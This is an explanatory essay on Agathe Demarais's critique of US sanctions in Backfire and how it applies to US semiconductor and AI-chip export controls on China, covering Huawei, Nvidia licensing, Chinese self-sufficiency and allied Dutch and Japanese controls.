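# Agathe Demarais on US semiconductor and AI chip export controls against China

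## Demarais's case against sanctions and the chip controls it was applied to

Agathe Demarais is a French policy analyst who writes about how American economic pressure on other countries backfires on the United States. The main forms of pressure are sanctions, which penalise a country, firm or person by restricting trade or finance with them, and export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad or require a licence to do so. In *Backfire*, Demarais (2022) argues that US officials think such measures place little burden on the United States, although they often miss their goals and their side effects can harm American interests. Most of the book concerns sanctions on countries such as Iran, North Korea and Russia. Its closing chapters cover China and semiconductors, or chips, which both consumer electronics and artificial intelligence depend on.

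Demarais came to the subject as a civil servant. According to *The Sanctions Age* (2023), Phenomenal World's review of the book, she worked for the French Treasury in Moscow from 2010 to 2014, on the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea, and in Beirut from 2014 to 2017, where she followed the many sanctions programmes against Middle Eastern countries. She later ran global forecasting at the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of The Economist. She is now a senior policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, where she heads the geoeconomics and technology team, and she writes a column for Foreign Policy. The best-known American books on sanctions are by officials who helped design them, while Demarais worked for the government of France, whose companies had to obey them.

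By her own account and two others, Demarais finished her book well before the Biden administration introduced its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, though it came out a month after them. In her reply to reviewers in Jentleson, Ashford and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 16-19* (2024), she dates the manuscript to 2020 and 2021. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University and one of those reviewers, dates it to the beginning of 2022, and according to Phenomenal World she was putting the finishing touches on it when Russia invaded Ukraine that February. She was writing with the earlier campaign against the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei in mind, and her claims about anything broader are predictions, though a reader who bought the book new could easily have taken its last chapters for a comment on the October rules.

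### How sanctions backfire

Daniel McDowell of Syracuse University, another contributor to Jentleson and colleagues, identifies three effects of sanctions in the book's argument. First, sanctions hurt civilians more than the officials they are meant to influence. Bouts of inflation followed financial sanctions on Iran, Russia, Venezuela and the Democratic Republic of Congo, though Demarais admits that it is hard to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the governments' own mistakes. Second, sanctions divide the United States from its allies. Third, they push adversaries to build alternative economic networks, which make later sanctions less effective.

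The damage to alliances comes mostly from secondary sanctions, penalties that make foreign firms choose between the US market and the sanctioned country. Demarais's textbook case is the French energy company Total. According to Phenomenal World's account, Total signed a $4.8 billion agreement to develop an Iranian gas field after the Iran nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018, and by August Total had left Iran, even though France had not changed its policy.

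In a 2023 Brookings podcast interview, *Why US economic sanctions often fail*, she illustrated the third effect by likening sanctions to antibiotics, which save lives but breed resistance if doctors overuse them. The resistance she described was financial. China and Russia were trading in their own currencies, China had built a payment system called CIPS as a fallback from the SWIFT banking network, and some 300 million Chinese people were already using a central bank digital currency. She estimated that CIPS was then about a hundred times smaller than SWIFT by volume, so her claim is more about the trend than about size at the time.

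She thinks sanctions can work. In the same interview, she said they are more likely to succeed when they are short, their aim is narrow, the target is a partner with real ties to lose, its population can signal displeasure, and allies join in. The 2018 sanctions on Turkey, which sought the release of one American pastor, met several of these conditions, as did the pressure that brought Iran to the nuclear deal. She said most American programmes do not, and therefore have a low chance of success. She made an exception for the post-2022 sanctions on Russia, which she called "extremely effective".

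Reviewers have questioned how Demarais weighs the harm sanctions do and how she judges their success. McDowell accepts that American pressure over Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, strained relations with Europe, but thinks it was almost certainly worth it because the pipeline would have deepened Europe's dependence on Russia just before the war. Peterson (2023), in a review of *Backfire*, objects that the book tends to judge sanctions by whether the target makes concessions. Sanctions may also serve to contain a rival or warn third parties, and the most effective threats never become sanctions because the target gives way first.

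### Why export controls are "the sanctions of tomorrow"

Peterson's objection applies most strongly to the chip controls, which aim to deny China a capability rather than win a concession from it. Demarais nonetheless groups them with sanctions. In her reply in Jentleson and colleagues, she says a central theme of the book is that export controls will be "the sanctions of tomorrow". As Peterson reports it, she reasons by analogy with finance. Over two decades, American officials learned how much leverage they had from their country's central place in world finance, and other states learned it too and began building ways around it. The United States also holds a central place in chip technology, and Demarais expects the same sequence there.

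Demarais's concern about harm to civilians mostly does not apply to the chip controls, since a ban on AI processors does not raise the price of bread. Her concern about strain on allies does apply, because the controls need the cooperation of foreign equipment makers. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center observes in the roundtable that officials soon looked for ways to press allies and partners on chips as they had on Iran. Her argument that sanctions lead their targets to build alternatives also applies. McDowell reads Demarais as predicting that China will in time have its own "US proof" supply chains, at which point the controls will lose their effect. Ashford goes further and writes that the controls have so far mostly encouraged China's chip industry, but that is her own judgement, based on news from 2023, and Demarais could not have reached it in 2021.

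Chip controls also cost American companies business, an effect missing from McDowell's three. Lawfare's *Why the United States Is Losing the Tech War With China* reports that a handful of American designers sell almost half of the world's semiconductors and that Chinese manufacturers buy nearly 60% of the global supply. These figures are usually cited as proof of American leverage, but they equally show how much American firms could lose. According to Peterson, Demarais warns that tit-for-tat restrictions could let foreign competitors in and weaken the incentive for the research behind the American lead. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Backfire* quotes her larger fear from the closing chapters, that rival economic blocs would leave China immune to US sanctions and that decoupling "may well make the world a less safe place".

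Her five conditions offer a rough way to assess the chip controls, although she did not apply them to chips in the Brookings interview. China is certainly a partner with ties to lose, but the controls have no end date, their aim is broad, and Chinese voters cannot elect a government that promises to get them lifted. The participation of allies is the one condition Washington can do much about.

The Diplomat's *Europe's Misgivings About Sanctions Don't Bode Well for US Export Controls* (2023) discusses Demarais's book alongside an article by Sarah Bauerle Danzman and Emily Kilcrease, who call the analogy between chip controls and financial sanctions faulty. They argue that the chip supply chain is harder to weaponise than the financial system because its complexity lets the firms in it adapt. If so, chip controls should lose force faster than financial sanctions. But Demarais described giving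 up the dollar as a "very cheap fix", and replacing a lithography machine, the tool that prints circuit patterns on silicon, is far from cheap. Resistance in chips could therefore cost far more and take far longer than resistance in finance. The analogy suggests that chip controls will weaken over time, but gives little indication of how quickly.

### How a chip control works

The US Commerce Department can control exports to a particular buyer by putting it on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It can also control a technology by setting a technical description, and exports that meet the description then need a licence for every customer in the targeted country. In both cases the seller must apply for the licence before shipping, and the department can refuse.

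The US controls on China cover advanced chips and most of what is needed to make them. According to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*, the October 2022 rules covered advanced processors, including the Nvidia A100 and H100 used to train AI models; chipmaking equipment; and American personnel's work for China's semiconductor industry. The restriction on personnel matters because a factory that already owns American machines can still lose the American engineers who service them. By the end of Biden's term, the controls also covered advanced memory chips and design software, according to EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025).

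These controls would achieve little if foreign firms could fill the orders instead. The foreign direct product rule is meant to prevent this by extending US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Suppose HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, draws up a phone processor and orders it from a contract manufacturer in Taiwan. The chip never enters the United States, but the factory uses American equipment. Under the version of the rule that Asia Times' *Washington's China policy has lost its wei* (2020) describes, the manufacturer therefore needs US approval before it makes the chip. It can hardly avoid this requirement by changing suppliers, given the American lead in chip equipment and design software.

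The chip controls resemble secondary sanctions in that both force firms outside the United States to follow a policy that their own governments may never have adopted. A bank in Paris complies with US sanctions because it needs dollars, and a chip factory in Taiwan complies with the export controls because it needs American tools.

The effect of export controls depends heavily on the details of their scope. The US put SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, on the Entity List to restrict its manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below. (Nanometre figures name generations of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more advanced generations.) But the foreign direct product rules written for Huawei did not cover SMIC. According to Cutter's *Navigating Chip War*, SMIC could therefore get American equipment made in Southeast Asia and capable of manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below without a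 licence.

### The rules from 2019 to 2026

The campaign began with controls on Huawei, which are the ones Demarais could observe while writing. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei and, by Lawfare's account, hundreds of its affiliates on the Entity List. In May 2020 the Commerce Department applied the foreign direct product rule to chips that HiSilicon designed, and Huawei's legal orders for advanced chips ended that September. Cutter reports that Huawei gave up high-end smartphones because it lacked chips. CSIS's *Chip Race, China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel* describes its later return to that market with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC.

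On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration moved from restricting named firms to restricting whole technologies. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), writing in a Harvard law journal, call the result "an economic bomb". They report that the official aim was to cut off the sophisticated chips that support China's military modernisation, intelligence surveillance and broader economy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. CNAS (2023) interprets this as erasing the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips. The new rules were meant to hold back China's chip industry, a large change of purpose from cutting off Huawei, which had punished a single company.

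The United States then tightened the controls twice. After the first round, in October 2023, Nvidia released the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the new limits. *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs following a White House meeting* notes that the H20 had less processing power than the H100 but more memory and memory bandwidth, so some analysts doubted that it was hobbled for many purposes. On 2 December 2024, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three kinds of software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on. It also listed 140 more Chinese entities, including toolmakers, chipmakers and investment companies (L'Économiste Maghrébin, 2024).

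The second Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It said the restriction would hold "for the indefinite future", but it lasted about three months. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the control had been a bargaining tool in trade talks with Beijing. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their China sales in exchange for licences. Jennifer Lind, a Dartmouth College political scientist, told Fortune (2025) that the deal was "ruinous for a functioning export control regime", because whim had replaced any calculation about Chinese military power. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the H20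 licences as an attempt to return to the approach used before October 2022.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The government would take a 25% fee, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips would stay off limits (TechRadar, *Trump set to allow Nvidia H200 chips to be exported to China*). The administration eased the H200 restrictions again in January 2026, according to Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026).

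Meanwhile, *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs following a White House meeting* reports that by 2025 Chinese companies had got around the rules by buying top-of-the-line chips on the black market or paying for cloud access to chips in third countries, which did not violate the US controls at the time.

### From decoupling to de-risking

*Backfire* argues against decoupling, which means cutting all economic and technological ties with China. This was a real possibility when Demarais wrote. Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling* (April 2022) found that partial decoupling was "well underway" and that the US government was a primary driver. The vocabulary then changed. In March 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for Europe to de-risk and not decouple, and Biden adopted the phrase at the United Nations that September, according to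 GPPi's *Time to Get Serious with "De-Risking"* (2024).

In her 2024 reply in Jentleson and colleagues, Demarais accepts that US policy shifted from decoupling to de-risking, which she defines as relying less on China for critical goods and preventing transfers of technology that could help the Chinese military. She had told Kuo (2024), in the Diplomat interview *Assessing US Sanctions on China*, that Washington made this shift because it realised a full break would be hard to achieve, would raise inflation and would serve little purpose for goods such as toys. In *What the EU list of critical technologies tells us*, a commentary on PubAffairs Bruxelles, she called the American version of de-risking broader than the European one because it includes clean technology. Peterson is more sceptical of the shift and calls it an attempt to "rebrand".

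He has a point about chips. Biden endorsed de-risking in September 2023 and tightened the chip controls in October. This is consistent with Demarais's own definition of de-risking, half of which is blocking militarily useful technology. But it is awkward for her book, because its most sweeping warnings concern a complete break that Washington says it no longer wants, while the chip controls have outlasted the de-risking slogan and expanded. A case against the controls therefore has to rest on what they do to American firms, to Chinese chipmaking and to the allies who must help enforce them, rather than on the inflation and shortages of manufactured goods that full decoupling would bring.

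## How lost sales and Chinese self-sufficiency weaken the controls

*Backfire* treats the harm to American chip firms and the growth of Chinese ones as parts of a single process. Its main discussion is in chapter 10, which Peterson's review praises for examining each link in the chip supply chain and showing where American firms dominate and where they do not. As reviewers describe it, American firms that lose Chinese customers have less revenue and do less research, so their technical lead shrinks. Meanwhile, Chinese buyers turn to domestic suppliers, which improve as they get more orders, until the US has no technology left to withhold.

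The harshest wording of this argument comes second-hand, from Geopolitical Economy's *How Western sanctions blow back, hurting Europe, deepening Asian integration*. It cites page 180 of the book for the claim that losing China would be a "death warrant" for some US chip firms, because falling revenue could lead them to cut research and decline further. The article quotes the phrase without naming a speaker, so it may be Demarais's own or come from someone she quotes. Peterson's milder version is about weaker incentives rather than smaller budgets. A firm with plenty of cash may still invest less if it expects a smaller market for the result.

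Demarais herself made the first step of this argument, though about Europe, in an October 2023 commentary for PubAffairs Bruxelles. She wrote that export controls would limit European technology firms' revenue in China, which would make it hard for Brussels to win companies' support.

### Lost sales and research budgets

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models how losing Chinese sales would affect the American chip industry. ITIF is a Washington think tank that favours minimal chip controls. The paper's four scenarios range from a 10% loss of Chinese revenue, if the government blocks only listed companies, to full decoupling. Under full decoupling, ITIF estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year and cut research by about 24%, or $14 billion. Mainland Chinese firms would pick up only $9 billion of those sales, while South Korean firms would gain $21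 billion and European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms between $12 billion and $15 billion each. In the short run, then, Demarais's warning about competitors from third countries would matter more than her warning about Chinese ones.

The controls in force are much milder than full decoupling. If research fell in proportion to lost Chinese revenue, the 10% scenario would cut it by about 2.4%, which would be hard to distinguish from the industry's normal fluctuations.

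Research spending has risen at the firms most often cited as victims. When the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia told investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The charge was large because Nvidia could not easily sell the chips elsewhere. It equalled more than two fifths of Nvidia's $12.9 billion research spending in the previous financial year, but only about 4% of that year's $130.5 billion revenue. Nvidia sold almost no H20s in the quarter to October 2025, yet its revenue reached a record $57 billion and its research spending rose to $4.7 billion, from $3.4 billion a year earlier.

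Qualcomm, which makes phone processors, lost its Huawei business in stages. The China Project's *Huawei's made-in-China smartphone has Washington scratching its head* (2023) reports that Qualcomm got a licence to sell Huawei its less advanced 4G chips, which went into the Mate 50 phone, and that the US government then stopped granting licences in January 2023. In May 2024 the government revoked Qualcomm's existing licence. Qualcomm's revenue still rose from about $24 billion in its 2019 financial year, when Huawei went on the Entity List, to about $44 billion in 2025. Its annual research spending rose from $5.4 billion to about $9 billion over the same period.

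Makers of chipmaking equipment depend more heavily on China. Lam Research's Chinese revenue fell 10% year on year in the last quarter of 2024, to $1.4 billion, and China's share of its sales fell from 40% to 31%, according to Fortune (2025). But by these figures, Lam's total quarterly revenue rose from roughly $3.9 billion to $4.5 billion.

The fall in research that Demarais is said to have predicted has not appeared at these firms. The controls may still have reduced research spending, since Nvidia and Qualcomm might have spent even more with full access to China. ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026) finds that companies' sales there correlate with their research spending worldwide, but this is weak evidence, because successful firms tend to sell more everywhere and also to spend more on research. The AI boom is a better explanation for why research did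 not fall. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that a firm refused a licence has to find other buyers, and after 2022 demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply. Lost sales in one market do not lead to less research if another market grows fast enough, but such growth was hard to foresee in 2021.

The argument about lost sales may still hold for toolmakers if the boom ends. Southeast Asian countries are investing in chip factories, but Fortune reports that they lack both China's manufacturing and its consumer demand.

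### Huawei's phones

Huawei is the best test of the argument about self-sufficiency, because it lost its foreign suppliers earliest and most completely. Its 2020 phone, the Mate 40, used a 5-nanometre processor made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and radio components from the American firm Qorvo. In September 2020 the foreign direct product rule ended Huawei's orders at TSMC, and the later Mate 50 relied on Qualcomm for its processor.

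On 29 August 2023, Huawei quietly released the Mate 60 Pro while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* (Hogan, 2023) describes a "bombshell" teardown showing that the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000s, was a 7-nanometre chip made in China by SMIC. An American supplier had lost a customer to a Chinese one, much as reviewers say Demarais predicted.

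SMIC did this without the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. RSIS (2023), a Singaporean research school, suggests that it may have got similar results from older deep ultraviolet machines at a much higher cost. The older machines' light has a longer wavelength and cannot print such fine patterns in one exposure, but a factory can split one layer's pattern across several exposures and etching steps. Each extra step takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, so more chips come out faulty.

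Those who see the phone as proof of Chinese progress can point to both its design and its manufacturing. One of the analysts in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* noted that Huawei had its own custom processor and graphics designs, which it had lacked before, and concluded that the company's design skill had grown under US restrictions. China also had a 7-nanometre manufacturing process in use for a product on sale.

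Sceptics of China's chipmaking progress point to cost and volume. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* argues that the controls had limited China's ability to make cutting-edge chips at scale. It also reports Raimondo's statement that there was "no evidence" China could make the Mate 60 Pro's chips at scale. Her department ran the controls, so she had reason to say this, but Huawei's earlier phones partly support her. Its 2023 flagship, the Mate 60 Pro, had a less advanced chip than its 2020 model. The phone also still contained some foreign parts.

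Huawei's later phones weakened the claim that the chip was a one-off, but they did not show that SMIC had caught up. Fortune (2024) reported in April that the consultancy TechInsights had found a newer processor, the Kirin 9010, in Huawei's Pura 70. SMIC seemed to have made it on an enhanced version of the same 7-nanometre process. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made the Mate 80's processor on a further refinement of that process, but its circuits were still less densely packed than those made on TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. TSMC was making 5-nanometre chips for Huawei five years earlier.

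*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) accepts parts of both readings. The controls caused equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips in China, but Huawei came back arguably stronger. These claims are compatible because a company can sell expensive chips in a protected home market for years, and learn from the work, while remaining well behind the world's best manufacturer.

Other people have read Huawei's Mate 60 Pro as evidence for Demarais's thesis, but she does not mention Huawei's phones in two pieces where she had a good opportunity to cite them in support of her book. Her PubAffairs Bruxelles commentary appeared weeks after the Mate 60 Pro. Her December 2024 reply in Jentleson and colleagues discusses what the book got right about China, and there she calls prescient her attention to export controls as a policy tool and to China's alternative payment systems.

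### Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend AI processors are harder to manufacture than its phone processors, partly because they are much bigger. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. If D is 0.3, about 74% of phone processors measuring 1 square centimetre have no defects, compared with about 17% of AI processors measuring 6 square centimetres. Designers can make some flawed chips usable by switching off the damaged parts, but a process good enough for phones may still be a poor one for AI processors.

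For some time Huawei did not have to rely on SMIC alone. According to TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025), Miller, a historian, said in a July 2025 interview that a network of shell companies had smuggled several million TSMC chips to Huawei before the authorities shut it down in 2024. This complicates using Ascend as proof of self-sufficiency, since part of the supply came from Taiwan. The smuggling also counts against the controls, but as a failure of enforcement, which is different from Demarais's criticism.

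Estimates of China's AI chip output for 2025 were low. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that AI chips differ from other industries China has localized. Both men helped run the policy they were defending. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wanted the controls relaxed, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. His figure shows that the market had opened up for Chinese suppliers, but it doesn't show whether they could meet demand.

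China's domestic chip supply may increase. *The Chip War With China Is Failing*, a 2026 opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen and aims to start commercial-scale 7-nanometre production there as early as that year. This is still a target, and SMIC's 7-nanometre process was already used for a chip in a phone in 2023.

### Chinese equipment and the remaining gaps

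The United States still has some control over Chinese chips made with American tools, so the last step of Demarais's argument depends on whether China can replace those tools. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose by more than 53% in early 2025, although overall chip investment dipped slightly. But some of that money could have gone to foreign toolmakers, because factories that expect tighter controls have good reason to stock up on foreign machines while they can.

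The share of equipment that China makes for itself is therefore a better measure. Foreign Policy In Focus puts it at 13.6% in 2024, against a target of about 50% for 2025. If the first figure is right, foreign suppliers still provided about 86% of the equipment two years after the October 2022 rules. The same article cites a February 2026 analysis in American Affairs that found Chinese toolmakers far more mature than seemed plausible a few years before. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers another report with a similar conclusion. Chinese toolmakers may well have improved quickly from a low base, but China is still some way from self-sufficiency.

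China is strongest in older chips. In a discussion of the mature chips used in cars, medical devices and drones, MERICS, a German institute that studies China, estimates that the country has around 30% of the world's chip fabrication capacity. In advanced chips, Miller put SMIC five to six years behind TSMC in 2025 and blamed SMIC's dependence on Western equipment. EUV machines are the largest single gap. CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* discusses China's attempt to build its own, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype in Shenzhen could generate the necessary light but had not yet produced working chips.

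CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China's chip production fell by 9.8% in 2022, its first decline in several years, after the controls came in. But the broad rules arrived only in October, so they can explain little of the full-year fall.

Supply chains can also become "US proof", in McDowell's phrase, well before they become fully Chinese, because a Chinese factory could replace an American machine with a Japanese or Dutch one. A think-tank report carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes how toolmakers in other countries have used unilateral US controls to win new business in China. Ashford argues more generally in the roundtable that foreign companies may avoid American technology because they fear it will expose them to future sanctions. A Chinese company that has already lost a supplier overnight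 has more reason than most to fear this. American toolmakers could therefore lose their customers, and Washington some of its leverage, long before a Chinese firm can match American machines.

### Did Beijing need the push?

The most serious objection to this argument is that China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before the United States restricted them, so the controls cannot have created the goal. Miller makes this objection, and the dates support it. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in Chinese government support for chips from 2014 to 2030, a period that starts five years before Huawei went on the Entity List. Peterson raises the same objection to *Backfire*. He doubts that American restraint would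 stop a rising power from trying to escape American leverage, an effort that may be ordinary power politics.

Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that selling advanced chips to China will not keep it "hooked" on American technology, because Beijing intends to buy foreign chips while building up its own industry. In November 2026, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that sales would hold back Chinese industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*. If sales do not hold back that industry, refusing to sell may do little to speed up its growth.

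The objection refutes the claim that Washington gave Beijing the idea of self-sufficiency. It is less convincing against the claim that the controls sped up China's progress towards it, because a government can set a goal without changing what companies buy. According to CSIS's study of localisation, Beijing had pressed Chinese firms for decades to use domestic chips, with disappointing results. Foreign chips were generally better, and a phone maker that chose a worse one would lose customers. Domestic suppliers therefore missed out on demanding orders and the revenue and technical feedback that come with them.

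Export controls changed that calculation. A company on the Entity List may have no foreign option, and one that can still buy abroad may be cut off by the next rule, so it has reason to use a second-best domestic supplier as insurance. CSIS says that the controls are bringing Chinese customers' demand into line with what Chinese suppliers plan to make. Steinfeld (2025), a law journal article that takes the aims of US policy as given, likewise finds that Chinese firms, not only the state, have become more motivated to invest in domestic technology.

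The timing also fits Demarais's prediction. CSIS calls the US controls on the telecoms firm ZTE in April 2018 and on Huawei in 2019 a landmark for China's national security policy community, while acknowledging that self-sufficiency was already a top industrial policy. The goal then became urgent, and for Huawei a matter of survival. Demarais was writing just after this, and her prediction is most plausible as a claim that the controls would speed up the growth of Chinese chipmaking. No one can observe how fast it would have grown without them, so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement.

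The effect also varies by product. Huawei moved to SMIC because it had lost access to TSMC. Chinese AI companies could still buy weaker Nvidia chips legally and stronger ones on the black market, and many continued to prefer them. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology firms to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, which suggests that those firms did not already want to switch. American controls pushed private companies towards Chinese suppliers most strongly when they left no good alternative, and Beijing had to apply some of the pressure itself when companies could still buy American chips.

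## How the controls strain relations with allies

The United States cannot keep chipmaking tools from China on its own, because two foreign firms could supply much of what American companies are barred from selling. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and the leading maker of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes machines for several other steps in chip production and competes directly with American toolmakers. If Washington restricts only American firms, they lose sales to China, which may still get the tools elsewhere.

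The October 2022 rules avoided this problem for a while. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, they covered 11 types of advanced equipment for which China had no foreign substitute. CSIS says the United States acted before its allies because Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of controls, and because Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. But the policy would not last long without the Netherlands and Japan, because a ban on American machines gives foreign competitors a reason to develop substitutes, and no American company makes advanced lithography machines.

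### How the Dutch and Japanese controls came about

American pressure on the Dutch began before 2022. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic relations, reports that in 2019 an American official warned Dutch diplomats that "good allies" would not sell ASML's latest machines to China. The official added that ASML depended on American components and that Washington could stop their export to the Netherlands. The Dutch government suspended ASML's licence to export the machines to China, but CEPA says the episode left "a bitter hangover".

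The Biden administration then asked for limits on the previous generation of chipmaking machines too. It consulted allies before it issued the October 2022 rules, but it also threatened to block sales to China of equipment containing even a trace of US technology. In January 2023 the US, Dutch and Japanese governments reached a deal. According to ECFR's *The power of control*, they held no press conference, released no joint statement and avoided calling it an agreement.

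Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and cover 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September and cover ASML's more advanced DUV machines and some deposition tools. Both countries require a licence to export this equipment. According to War on the Rocks, a national security website, neither country's rules name China as the target.

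In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) compare American and allied laws governing export controls on particular buyers, particular uses and services, and identify gaps between them. Services matter because lithography machines need regular maintenance.

Almost eleven months passed between the American rules and the Dutch ones, and Chinese factories used the time to import more equipment. An essay on Vandenbroeck's world affairs website says that China quadrupled its imports of Dutch lithography machines in 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% that year. ASML said it was mostly delivering machines ordered in 2022 or earlier, when it could not meet demand. If so, panic buying explains at most part of the surge. The same essay reports that China imported a record of about $26 billion of chipmaking equipment of all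 kinds in the first seven months of 2024, while governments debated tighter limits.

Negotiating with allies delays the controls, which gives China time to stockpile. This problem is separate from the allied resentment that concerns Demarais. It is also an argument for the kind of unilateral pressure she criticises, since a rule that Washington imposes on foreign firms can take effect at once.

### The quarrels Demarais had in mind

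In her reply in Jentleson and colleagues, Demarais writes that a central theme of *Backfire* is that unilateral sanctions, especially secondary sanctions, can fuel disputes with allies. According to the book's preface, resentment of US sanctions is leading friends as well as foes to look for other ways of doing business.

An early example of this strain is the dispute over a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for the pipeline, including equipment they made under American licences. European governments told the firms to honour their contracts. Washington penalised the firms, then dropped the measures in November 1982. Drezner quotes Demarais's remark that the quarrel over Nord Stream 2 in the late 2010s "looks like a repeat of the 1982 dispute".

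In 2018 Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran, which drove out Total and other European companies. European governments responded by setting up INSTEX, a barter-based system meant to let trade with Iran continue out of reach of US sanctions. Jentleson quotes Demarais's view that INSTEX was "clever on paper" but had serious flaws. He concludes that there was plenty of resentment but not much of an alternative.

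Although the remark about 1982 compares two gas pipelines, the 1982 dispute resembles the chip controls more closely than the Iranian one does, because Washington's power over the European firms came partly from American technology and not from the dollar. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds similar trouble in CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their Cold War export controls. Conditions for cooperation were highly favourable, yet members mistrusted one another and some firms broke the rules. The United States grew frustrated with enforcement and imposed extraterritorial controls, which caused political crises in the alliances.

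Ashford connects this to chips by observing that officials went from pressing China to pressing allies, and Demarais approvingly quotes her comparison with sanctions in the reply. The pattern fits the 2022 rules and the deal that followed, but not the whole history, because Washington was already pressing the Dutch about ASML in 2019. The most advanced lithography machines were Dutch, so Washington had no American supplier to restrict first.

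### Did Biden put unity first on chips?

Demarais concedes that the Biden administration behaved differently from its predecessors. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, she writes, Washington "prioritised transatlantic unity over sanctions robustness" and held back from imposing secondary sanctions on large parts of the Russian economy. In her reply, she doesn't extend this judgement to chips, though she lists collaboration with allies among the tools of American de-risking.

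The Biden administration's record on chips was mixed. It negotiated the 2023 controls with allies rather than trying to impose them. In 2024 it wanted tighter limits and threatened to use the foreign direct product rule on allied toolmakers. CEPA's *No Carrots, Just Sticks* reports that officials then backtracked and suggested they would exclude the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The rule issued that December exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment but not South Korean equipment.

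Biden cared enough about unity not to carry out the threat against the two most important allies, but they still had to negotiate under it. Unity was also easier over Russia, because it had started a war in Europe and most European governments wanted to punish it. On China, Washington was asking allies to give up sales for a policy it had designed.

### Chinese retaliation

China's response to the controls has also hurt allies. Beijing began restricting exports of critical minerals in August 2023. In December 2024, immediately after new American chip controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain superhard materials to the United States, according to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*. The chip industry uses gallium and germanium.

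Although that ban named only the United States, the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's Mineral Export Restrictions* (2025) finds that both the United States and the Netherlands faced what amounted to a complete export ban on some minerals before China announced any. Chinese exports of unwrought gallium were close to zero throughout 2025, and the metal's price in Europe rose by 365%. According to Vandenbroeck's site, Beijing has also threatened to cut off Japan's mineral supplies in response to semiconductor controls.

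According to EUISS, after China restricted mineral supplies to most of the world in 2025, Trump lowered tariffs on China, allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again and rolled back some other technology restrictions. European companies had faced the same shortages, but Washington and Beijing settled the concessions between themselves. EUISS counts such "G2" bargains among the threats Europe now faces.

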